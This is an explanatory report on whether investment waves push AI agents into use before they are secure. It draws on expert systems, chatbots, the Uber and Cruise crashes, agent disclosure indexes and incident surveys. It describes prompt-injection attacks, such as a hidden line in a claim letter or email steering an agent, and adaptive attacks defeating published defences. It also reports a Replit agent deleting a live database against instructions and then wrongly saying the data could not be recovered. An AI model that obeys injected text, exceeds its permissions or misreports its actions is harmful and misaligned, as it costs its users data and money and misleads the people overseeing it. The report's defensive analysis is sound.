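A good test would find startups that changed their description but not their product. Researchers could compare old versions of the startups' websites with their product documentation to separate a copilot that became an agent from one that was only renamed. They would then match each relabelled startup with one that kept its old description but had the same stage, field, revenue and growth before the change. If the relabelled startups' chance of raising another round rose more than the others' did, the difference would be an estimate of the label's effect.

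The main difficulty in measuring the label's effect would be timing, because founders probably rewrite their descriptions just before they look for money. Relabelled startups would then raise more rounds in the following months even if investors ignored the label. The comparison group should therefore consist of startups that were also looking for money.

An experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could show investors descriptions of a startup that are identical except that the product is randomly called an agent or an assistant. They could tell the investors that the startups are invented, but offer introductions to real ones that match their ratings to give them a reason to answer honestly. This would measure whether the label affects whom investors want to meet, which is where Di Biase thinks it works, but not whether it still matters after they investigate the startup.

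The study of real startups would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about this many startups:

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If the label explained the whole gap in second-round funding rates between AI startups and others (12.1% against 6.9%), the study would need about 500 startups in each group to detect its effect. If the label explained only two percentage points of the gap, the study would need about 2,850 in each.

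Researchers would also need to know which startups tried and failed to raise money, but deal databases mostly record the ones that succeeded. Venture firms and startup accelerators keep the pitches they reject, so a few large ones could supply much of the missing data.

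## What earlier waves of AI investment built and left behind

The systems a startup deploys matter more for safety than what it calls its product. Earlier waves of AI investment offer some evidence on whether enthusiasm leads companies to deploy systems before they are fit for use. A system is fit for use if it works reliably where people depend on it and has tested safeguards against the failures its makers know about. A chatbot that annoys shoppers and a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian both fail this test, but the car does far more harm.

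### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that uses hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. The boom of the 1980s began with a successful one called XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started using in 1980 to check that each order included all the parts the customer's computer would need. By 1986 XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook also reports that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

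Governments paid for part of this growth. Japan announced a ten-year plan for intelligent computers in 1981, and the US military responded with a large programme. Private investors backed companies that sold tools for writing expert systems. They also backed companies, such as Symbolics, that made Lisp machines, which were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

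Ordinary workstations ended the market for Lisp machines around 1987 by running Lisp well enough for much less money. Expert systems declined more slowly, and largely because they were hard to keep up to date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. Banks and insurers still use rule-based software to help make routine decisions, though people usually don't call it AI.

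Few of these systems could hurt anyone. If XCON made a mistake, a computer might arrive without a cable, and a technician would notice. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, did about as well as specialists in a blind test, but hospitals never adopted it for routine care. The boom's main harm was to the many companies left with software that cost more to maintain than they had expected.

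### The chatbots of 2016

The chatbot wave had a much weaker trigger. In late 2015 the workplace messaging company Slack pledged $80 million for startups building bots on its platform, and Facebook opened Messenger to bots the following spring. Mattermark's *Trend-Following Investors and Investor-Following Trends*, written in September 2016, found no surge in customer demand behind the excitement and no technical breakthrough that made bots work well.

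There had been breakthroughs elsewhere, though. Bradley Momberger, a software engineer who built bots as a hobby, told Mattermark that Google's Go-playing program and voice assistants such as Siri had convinced people that computers were getting smarter. Progress at a board game is little evidence that a program can book a flight, but investors and founders could easily take it as a sign that one could.

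Investment in bots may also have been smaller than the publicity suggested. Slack's pledge was well under 1% of what US AI companies raised in 2016. Parker Thompson of the fundraising site AngelList said his company had not seen many bot deals and that hype had mostly led existing companies to present themselves differently.

The bots that reached the public ordered goods, reported the weather and arranged meetings, often badly. Journalists found that people were doing some of the work of supposedly automatic assistants. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay was clearly unfit for public use, but venture investors weren't responsible because Microsoft had paid for it.

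The wave lasted about a year and ended because people tried the bots and went back to apps and websites. It left behind the connections that let a business answer customers inside a messaging app, which were useful once language models improved. Most users of a bad bot lost only some time, because it could do little beyond producing text.

### Changing words and fields

The vocabulary of startup descriptions changed quickly between 2010 and 2016. *These Are the Hottest Words Found in Startup Descriptions* (Belanger, 2016) reports an analysis by the research firm CB Insights, which covered thousands of companies that had raised a first round of venture capital since 2010. The word "social" appeared in 12% of descriptions in 2010 and 4% in 2016. "Mobile" peaked in 2012 and "app" in 2013. "Solar" and "carbon" were among the words that fell most, while "machine learning", "natural language" and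 "artificial intelligence" were among those that rose most.

"Social" and "mobile" may have become less common in company descriptions for reasons other than fashion. CB Insights thought "social" had declined because a few large networks had won the market, which left less room for copies. Founders may also have stopped writing "mobile" once everyone expected a product to work on a phone. And because all of these companies had raised money, we can't tell from their descriptions whether founders changed their plans or investors picked different founders.

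Interviews give a better idea of why founders choose their words. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) spoke to 23 people at 20 early-stage AI startups. Thirteen of them said "AI" had no precise technical meaning but helped to win over investors or clients. Several disliked the exaggeration but used the word anyway. They tried to keep their technical work rigorous while marketing it in terms they didn't respect, so a startup's language can be a poor guide to how carefully it builds.

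Deal records show that investors' choices converged too. In *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space*, Carniel, Gastaud and Dalle (2019) studied about 52,000 US startups and 110,000 funding rounds between 2000 and 2017. For each year, they recorded how each investor divided its deals among 28 fields and measured how far that mix was from the average. Investors moved closer to the average until 2013 or 2014, with a sudden shift from 2010, and then moved apart again.

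Investors had converged on the fairly simple consumer products that accelerators favoured. An accelerator takes in a group of very young startups, coaches them for three to six months and receives a small stake in each. Carniel and colleagues say consumer startups suited this model because they could build a prototype in a few months. If they are right, the length of accelerator programmes influenced which products got made.

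However, smartphones spread in the same years and would have drawn investors toward consumer apps anyway. The data also exclude startups that had since closed, so they under-represent fields where many companies failed. The data support the claim that investors crowd into the same fields and later leave together, but they don't show whether the products were ready.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for agents, because investors spent heavily on systems that act on their own and can injure people who never agreed to use them. Google had been working on the technology since 2009, and image recognition improved quickly after 2012. Investors got a large exit in March 2016, when General Motors bought a majority of Cruise, a three-year-old San Francisco startup, in a deal that valued it at $1 billion, according to Mathews's (2024) investigation for *Fortune*. Cruise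 had about 40 engineers, so the valuation came to roughly $25 million per engineer.

Carmakers and technology companies provided much of the later money for self-driving vehicles. GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years. In 2022 Bloomberg, citing the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that the whole industry had spent about $100 billion. By then some backers had lost patience. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, that autumn, and the delivery startup Nuro laid off a fifth of its staff, CBT News reported.

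### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber set up its self-driving division in 2015 and employed more than 1,000 people there by March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several safeguards that were missing or switched off.

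The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, even though the company trained its human operators to watch for them.

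The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that the car would not stop suddenly for false alarms. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the software was designed not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision or reduced its force, but Uber had turned it off because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's.

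That left the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as the reason nobody had prevented it. The division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

Commercial pressure does not appear in any of the NTSB's 19 findings. The nearest thing to it is Uber's decision, about five months before the crash, to put one operator in each car instead of two. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the second operator's job, and that using one operator let it run more test vehicles. With the same staff, it could run up to twice as many cars at once. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, kept two operators.

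Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the *New York Times* that Uber's cars were struggling to travel 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 miles in California. The companies may have counted differently, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. The article also described pressure inside Uber to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. The reporting is credible and based on company documents, but the NTSB did not adopt it as an explanation.

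The changes Uber made after the crash are the strongest evidence that it had tested on public roads too early. It resumed testing nine months later with two operators in the car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, live monitoring of the operators' attention and a top speed of 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before impact. Most of these safeguards had been available before the crash.

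### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise went further than Uber and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. That September its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told a Goldman Sachs conference that Cruise would enter Phoenix and Austin within 90 days, double or triple its fleet of about 70 cars by the end of the year and reach $1 billion in revenue by 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2022). In December he wrote on Twitter that "we are entering the golden years of AV expansion", according to Michigan Public's *Driverless car startup Cruise's no good, terrible year* (2023).

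A former employee told Mathews that Cruise's internal goal for 2023 was $150 million in annual revenue. Cruise could not reach that goal without putting many more cars on the street. With 70 cars, each would have had to earn almost $5,900 a day. Cruise later recalled 950 driverless systems, according to its filing with the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. With that many cars, each would have had to earn about $430 a day.

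On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as programmed, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a careful human driver would probably have hit her too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

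Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. By a standard statistical rule, five million miles without an injury is still consistent with a true rate as high as one injury every 1.7 million miles. A company must drive a great many miles to establish that its cars are safe, which is a reason to add cars slowly and stop when something goes wrong.

Mathews heard conflicting accounts of whether Cruise did this. One former employee said the cars "were not ready" and described them freezing at intersections. Another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, when even small problems could lead it to shrink or halt the fleet. Both accounts could be true if Cruise became less cautious as it grew. According to notes by Luu, a software engineer, on the company's investigation, safety staff and engineers asked the day after the collision whether to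 ground the fleet, and Vogt and the chief operating officer refused to do so.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel for that investigation, and Cruise filed the firm's report with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). The report found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not mention it in their first meetings with regulators. They played a video instead, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. They also said executives had fixated on correcting false headlines while Cruise was trying to expand in the city.

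The lawyers said the safety of the cars was outside their mandate, so their report can't show whether Cruise had expanded too fast. They found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators. But in a later deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving a false record to a federal investigation with intent to influence it and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

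Other explanations for the rollout's speed are inferences. Riggs, in *On GM & Cruise*, contrasts Cruise's "really aggressive scaling strategy" with Waymo's. The newsletter apperceptive argues that Cruise had run out of willing outside investors and brought Vogt back as chief executive to prove that robotaxis could earn money. This is plausible because Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023. Fortune (2023) adds that Cruise was central to how GM presented itself to shareholders. But these pressures came mainly from a carmaker and its shareholders, and a startup raising its Series A may face different ones.

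California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023, and Cruise withdrew its cars nationwide. The Star (2024) reported that Cruise's new leaders said they were in no rush to return. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after Ford and Volkswagen had left the field, according to Fortune (2024).

### Waymo's slower rollout

Waymo had as much money as Cruise but expanded more slowly. It opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after Google started the project. In late 2022, when Cruise was charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, Waymo had permission to carry passengers there without a driver but needed another permit to charge them.

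Cruise and Waymo robotaxis shared the same streets for part of 2023. Both fleets had cars that stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025). Waymo kept its permit and continued to grow.

Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company's own figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes.

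These results are strong for injuries but cannot yet show much about deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only one or two over that distance. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses, and one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica the following month.

Waymo is good evidence that abundant money doesn't always force autonomous systems into use too early. Its parent company, Alphabet, could afford to wait, but GM could too, for a time. Waymo also had a head start of several years and may have had better technology. A comparison of only two companies can't separate the effect of patience from the effect of a better product.

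### From copilots to agents

Copilots spread much faster than robotaxis, mainly because a person approves their output. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of its programming assistant Copilot in June 2021 and put it on general sale a year later. The trigger was a technical advance by OpenAI, which had trained a language model on enough code to suggest useful lines. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought in far more users and money, and by 2024 software companies were selling copilots for email, spreadsheets and legal documents.

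Copilot's early code suggestions were often insecure. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021) tested Copilot on 89 programming tasks chosen because they invite common security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. A system that inserted such code into working software on its own would not have been fit for use.

Copilot could only suggest code to a programmer. GitHub reported in 2023 that programmers accepted about 30% of suggestions, and accepted code still had to pass their employers' usual tests and reviews. Copilots did less harm than the quality of their output would suggest because companies had put them into a process that already included several checks for mistakes before code reached customers.

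This protection was imperfect even then. In an experiment with 47 people, Perry and colleagues (2023) found that those who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Products then moved gradually from suggesting to acting. Assistants that had completed single lines began to edit several files and ask the programmer to accept the changes. The next versions ran tests and other commands, at first asking permission for each one and later without asking. In March 2024 Cognition announced Devin, which it called an AI software engineer. That October Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in February 2025 it introduced Claude Code.

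At each step, one approval covered more of the work. A programmer using the first Copilot judged a few lines at a time, while someone supervising an agent may have to judge several hundred lines and a series of commands that have already run. According to the NTSB's report on Tempe, people tend to be poor at monitoring automated systems and get worse as the systems become more reliable, because there is less to notice. Herzberg's death followed many uneventful trips. The operator had driven the same route 73 times, and Uber had removed the second person from the car partly because the job seemed to have become easier.

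Programmers can undo most of a copilot's mistakes before anyone else depends on the code. An agent that sends money or deletes records may act before anyone can review the action, so the good record of copilots is weak evidence about such agents.

### Comparing the waves

| Wave | Main trigger | What stopped or changed it | What remained | In use before it was fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems, 1980s | XCON's savings at DEC | Upkeep costs and cheaper computers | Rule-based business software | Often oversold, rarely dangerous |
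| Chatbots, 2016 | New messaging platforms and publicity | Users lost interest | Customer-service tools | Yes, mostly at little cost |
| Self-driving cars, from 2015 | Better image recognition and GM's purchase of Cruise | Accidents, losses and a lost permit | Waymo's service | Yes at Uber and probably at Cruise; less clearly at Waymo |
| Copilots, 2021–2024 | Language models trained on code | Products that could act alone | Coding assistants and agents | Not fit to work alone, but usable with review |

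In all four waves, companies released some products that worked worse than promised. The harm depended less on how much money they had raised than on what the product could do before a person stepped in. The output of XCON and the early copilots went to someone who could reject it. Uber gave the job of stepping in to one operator and did not check that she was doing it.

Four waves are too few to estimate how often investment leads to premature use, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Uber and Cruise because their cars hurt someone, which is also why investigators collected so much evidence about them. Successful deployments get less attention. In 2012, Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a venture-backed maker of robots that carried shelves around warehouses. Kiva's robots worked without drivers from the start, in areas that people did not normally enter.

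## Whether agents are in use before they can be secured

Kiva's customers could keep people out of the robots' work area, but anyone can send a message to an AI agent that reads email, and some senders will try to misdirect it. Security maturity is the extent to which a system's known weaknesses have defences that are tested, effective and widely used. A defence doesn't count if it works only in a research paper or if most customers leave it switched off.

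### What a secure agent would need

The fullest official list of defences is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. One of the American co-authors, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced it on May 1, according to CISA (2026). Suppose the founder with the insurance software now sells an agent that reads claims and pays the small ones. To be secure, it would need roughly the following:

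- Resistance to prompt injection, so that a sentence hidden in a repair bill cannot change what the agent does.
- Limited permissions. The agent can open the claim it is working on and pay up to a fixed amount, but it cannot read other customers' files or extend its own access.
- Its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends, so that nobody can mistake the agent's payments for a clerk's.
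- Logs of what it read and did, which the agent itself cannot alter.
- A way to stop it partway through a task and to reverse what it has done.
- Testing by people outside the company that built it.

The guidance describes a hypothetical case of what happens without them. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every payment.

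The agencies also want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. Approval helps only if the person pays attention, and Uber's operator in Tempe did not.

Companies already know how to do much of the work of securing agents. For decades, banks have limited what their employees can open and pay for, and similar methods work for software. Defences against prompt injection and methods for testing agents are still immature. The ACSC and its partners write that the results of existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording and that the evaluations capture only part of real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Security agencies tend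 to be cautious, since other people bear the consequences of a slower rollout, but this advice is still very restrictive for a product that companies are already buying in bulk.

Developers of the most capable agents are also still working out how to respond when one misbehaves. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test such agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, securing the monitors themselves, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. The agencies expect the details of these practices to keep changing as new technical solutions emerge.

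### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text. An insurer might use a model to decide whether a claim is valid. If the claimant's letter includes an instruction to approve the claim, the model may treat it like an instruction from the insurer. The claimant could therefore influence the decision without any access to the insurer's computers.

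Programmers faced a similar problem with databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form meant for, say, a surname, and a badly written website runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending the database the command first, with a blank in it, and the surname separately. The database treats anything that fills the blank as a value, never as a command.

Models have no equivalent of the blank. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking the claimant's letter as data, training the model to prefer the insurer's instructions, or scanning for suspicious text. Blocking known phrases is the least promising defense, because an attacker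 can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Published success rates for such defences have often been too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had stopped nearly every attack in their original published tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Newer models may well be more resistant, but these results are good reason to distrust any defence that has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

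A defence that stops 99% of attacks can still fail against a persistent attacker. If an attacker sends 300 different emails to a company's agent, and each independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A 99% success rate would be excellent for a spam filter, because one spam message in the inbox does little harm, but one successful attack on an agent that can send money could be very expensive.

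Companies can make more progress by limiting the damage a successful attack can do. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a more elaborate safeguard in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break the rules. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for strong protection, but somebody has to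 write the rules, and a letter containing false claims can still produce a misleading summary.

Developers can therefore make agents much safer now if they accept less flexibility. The history of SQL injection suggests that many won't accept it until attacks force them to. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL databases and few had dealt with the risk. David C thinks prompt injection could follow the same course, and it lacks the complete fix that SQL injection had.

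### What companies disclose about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers disclose about 30 prominent AI agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal over several steps, change things on a computer and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming. Finally, it needed heavy search traffic, many followers on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or took part in one of several AI safety and transparency initiatives.

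The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in all, as of the end of 2025. They relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not run their own tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

| What a secure agent needs | What the Index found for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection | 7 have documented defences |
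| Limited permissions | 8 limit what the agent's tools may do; 9 isolate the agent from the rest of the system |
| Its own identity | 7 have stable identifiers that websites can check; 6 look like an ordinary Chrome browser |
| Logs | 10 show detailed records of actions; 12 offer no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice at the usage limit |
| A way to stop it | 20 have a documented pause or stop control; 4 that act autonomously have none documented |
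| Outside testing | 3 have documented tests; 23 have no information |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no results from their own safety tests either. Developers have published capability scores for nine agents, but safety reports about the agent itself for only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use). Reports on the underlying model are a poor substitute, because much of the danger comes from the tools, memory and permissions that the developer adds.

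The absence of published test results is weak evidence that an agent lacks defences. A company selling to banks may share its results privately, and 18 of the 30 agents have schemes for outsiders to report weaknesses. But a customer who cannot see any results has trouble telling a tested agent from an untested one. The Index also leaves out agents that only write code, and its entry rules favour large or famous developers, so it reveals little about the thousands of young startups that venture funds back.

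A later, larger review, the AI Risk Quadrant, scored 100 agents in the second quarter of 2026 on how many ways an attacker could reach them, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and how strong their defences were. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that 11% combined high exposure with strong defences. Its headline claim that only 11% "survive a single hostile document" misrepresents this result, because an agent with few ways in would be excluded from the 11% even if it were perfectly safe. In the more useful ranking by type, coding agents and agents that operate a computer had the widest exposure, the greatest potential for damage and the weakest defences.

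Tech Times also mentions the benchmark BeSafe-Bench, on which none of 13 agents completed as many as 40% of the tasks while respecting every safety constraint. An agent can fail a task because it is incompetent rather than unsafe, so the figure probably overstates the danger.

### What the incident surveys count

In surveys, the share of organisations that have had trouble with agents ranges from a fifth to nearly all. The lowest figure is in NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), and the highest is in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data company Rubrik supported. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports figures in between in *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, and *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), which Token Security commissioned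 and whose sample The Paypers describes. *AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) examines a newer survey commissioned by IRONSCALES.

| Sponsor and what it sells | Sample and date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust: agent security | 164 security and data leaders, August–September 2025 | A security incident related to AI agents | 19.5% |
| Zenity: agent security | Enterprises, published April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
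| Token Security: control of software identities | 418 IT and security staff, January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in a year | 65% |
| IRONSCALES: email security | 501 US managers in IT and security, September 2026 | An agent acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in a year | 77% (57% confirmed) |
| Rubrik: data recovery and agent monitoring | 804 executives at large firms running agents, December 2025–January 2026 | A "disruptive" agent-related incident | 98% |

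The figures differ partly because the definitions do. Of these five, only the IRONSCALES survey separates confirmed from suspected cases, and excluding the suspected ones lowers its total by 20 points. Its category is also very broad, since an agent that relies on an outdated web page has arguably acted on misleading content without any attacker. IRONSCALES (2026) nevertheless described the 77% as "security incidents" in its press release. The term "disruptive" is looser still, because an agent that crashes and delays a report could qualify.

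The incident rate also depends on who was surveyed. NeuralTrust's figure is low partly because 46% of its respondents had not started using agents and another 40% were only running pilots. If every incident happened at an organisation with at least a pilot, the rate among those organisations was about 36%. These adoption figures contradict the report's headline that 72% have deployed agents or are scaling them up.

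Rubrik's figure is high partly because everyone in the sample worked at a large company that was running agents. Suppose such a company has 200 agents, and each has a 2% chance of causing a disruptive incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Nearly every such company could therefore have an incident in a given year even if each agent caused one only about once in 50 years.

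Three more surveys from the autumn of 2026 have equally striking headlines and measure different things:

- ServiceNow found that 88% of UK firms had an "agentic security incident" in a year, as Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, reports.
- Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs and found insider risk from agents at 95% of companies, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.
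- The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope, according to Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. An agent can do that without causing a security breach.

Most of the sponsors sell protection for agents, and their surveys tended to find the problems that their own products solve. Rubrik sells recovery tools, and the survey it supported found that only 30% of organisations had robust, fully tested ways to undo an agent's actions. Token Security manages software identities, and its survey found that 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about. Respondents may also exaggerate, since reporting a crisis helps a security manager argue for a bigger budget.

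There is less reason to discount survey answers about specific controls than reported incident rates. Whether a company has a formal process for retiring old agents is a yes-or-no question, and only 21% said they had one in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security. In Economist Enterprise's survey, 90% of executives said they deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate them, but this is weaker evidence because people tend to agree with statements like that.

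Perhaps half of the large organisations using agents have had at least one confirmed incident, and serious incidents seem to be less common. In the Token Security survey, 35% of the organisations with an incident lost money, or about 23% of everyone surveyed. Nobody has published reliable figures for how much they lost.

### Incidents in products on sale

Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents they studied. Researchers found some of the clearest examples of prompt injection weaknesses before criminals were known to have used them. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

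Researchers also found several weaknesses that year in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity with a built-in agent. Text on a malicious web page could steer the agent, and another flaw exposed data from services the user had connected. Once given a task, Comet works without further approval, so the user had little chance to notice an attack. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation or outside test of Comet.

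An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent not to change anything, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. The agent had permission to alter live data while it was still developing the program, and the only safeguard was an instruction in plain language. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

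The largest of these incidents, in August 2025, involved stolen credentials rather than prompt injection. The credentials connected Drift, a sales chatbot, to its customers' other software, and the attackers used them to copy business records. Google's security researchers estimated that the attack affected more than 700 organisations. Limited, short-lived credentials would have reduced the damage. Drift did less on its own than most agents do, but any agent with lasting access to many customers' systems creates the same danger.

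In *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), a commentary for CyberScoop, Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of 2026's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the outside code and tools a product depends on. Vuksan heads a company that sells supply chain security, so he has reason to stress this route. But the Drift case supports his broader point that ordinary weaknesses can matter as much as the model. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for prompt injection, so it may become as common a route as the supply chain.

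### Which uses have outrun their defences

The danger is greatest when an agent reads text from strangers and can also do harm with its access. An agent that reads only a company's own calendar and suggests meeting times is low-risk even if its model is easy to fool. An agent that handles insurance claims is riskier because claimants write part of what it reads. If it drafts decisions for a clerk, a successful attack produces a bad draft, but if it pays claims itself, the attacker may get the money before anyone checks.

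Many organisations make this distinction. In the Token Security survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the rest, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% ran agents fully autonomously. On paper, most companies are fairly close to what the five governments recommend.

Their controls look weaker in practice. Hinton reports that agents can reach the inbox, which contains text from strangers, at about half of the companies that use them. Security teams lead the approval of agents at only 6% of those companies. When an agent exceeds its scope, only 11% of the organisations in the Token Security survey block the action automatically, according to The Paypers. In the Trellix survey, detecting and responding to an incident took an average of 15 hours, which is too slow to stop a payment or an email.

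In some important jobs, agents are therefore in use before they can be secured. These jobs combine outside text with access to private data, money or live systems. For drafting, internal search and other easily reversed work, existing defences are mostly adequate if companies switch them on. Coding includes both kinds of work. A programmer can reject a bad edit, but a coding agent may also download outside software, run commands and hold passwords to live systems.

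## Whether investor pressure is the reason, and whether security funding catches up

Agents are doing some jobs before anyone can secure them, but investors may not be the reason. People who blame investors argue that a startup has to grow fast to raise its next round, so it releases its agent before finishing the security work. If they are right, venture-backed agents should be less secure than similar agents whose makers don't have to raise money.

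All three steps have to hold in the same startup. If each holds in 70% of startups, independently of the others, all three hold in about a third of them (0.7³). Investor pressure could then be a cause of weak security without explaining most insecure agents.

In the table, "shown" means direct evidence supports the claim, "plausible" means the evidence is indirect, and "untested" means nobody seems to have measured it. The last two rows cover the counterargument that investors also pay for the remedy.

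| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| Startups need fast growth to raise their next round | Shown |
| The need for growth makes them release agents earlier | Plausible |
| Earlier release makes agents less secure | Plausible |
| Venture-backed agents are less secure than comparable ones | Untested |
| Investors are funding defences for agents | Shown |
| Those defences are making agents in use safer | Untested |

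The first claim is the easiest to support, because investors openly say they expect growth, and the revenue bar for a Series A has roughly tripled in a few years. The best evidence for the second comes from self-driving cars. Cruise had steep revenue goals and Uber was pushing to launch by the end of the year, but neither was a young startup deciding when to sell its first agent. Nobody has checked whether startups with two years of money left release their agents later than startups with six months left.

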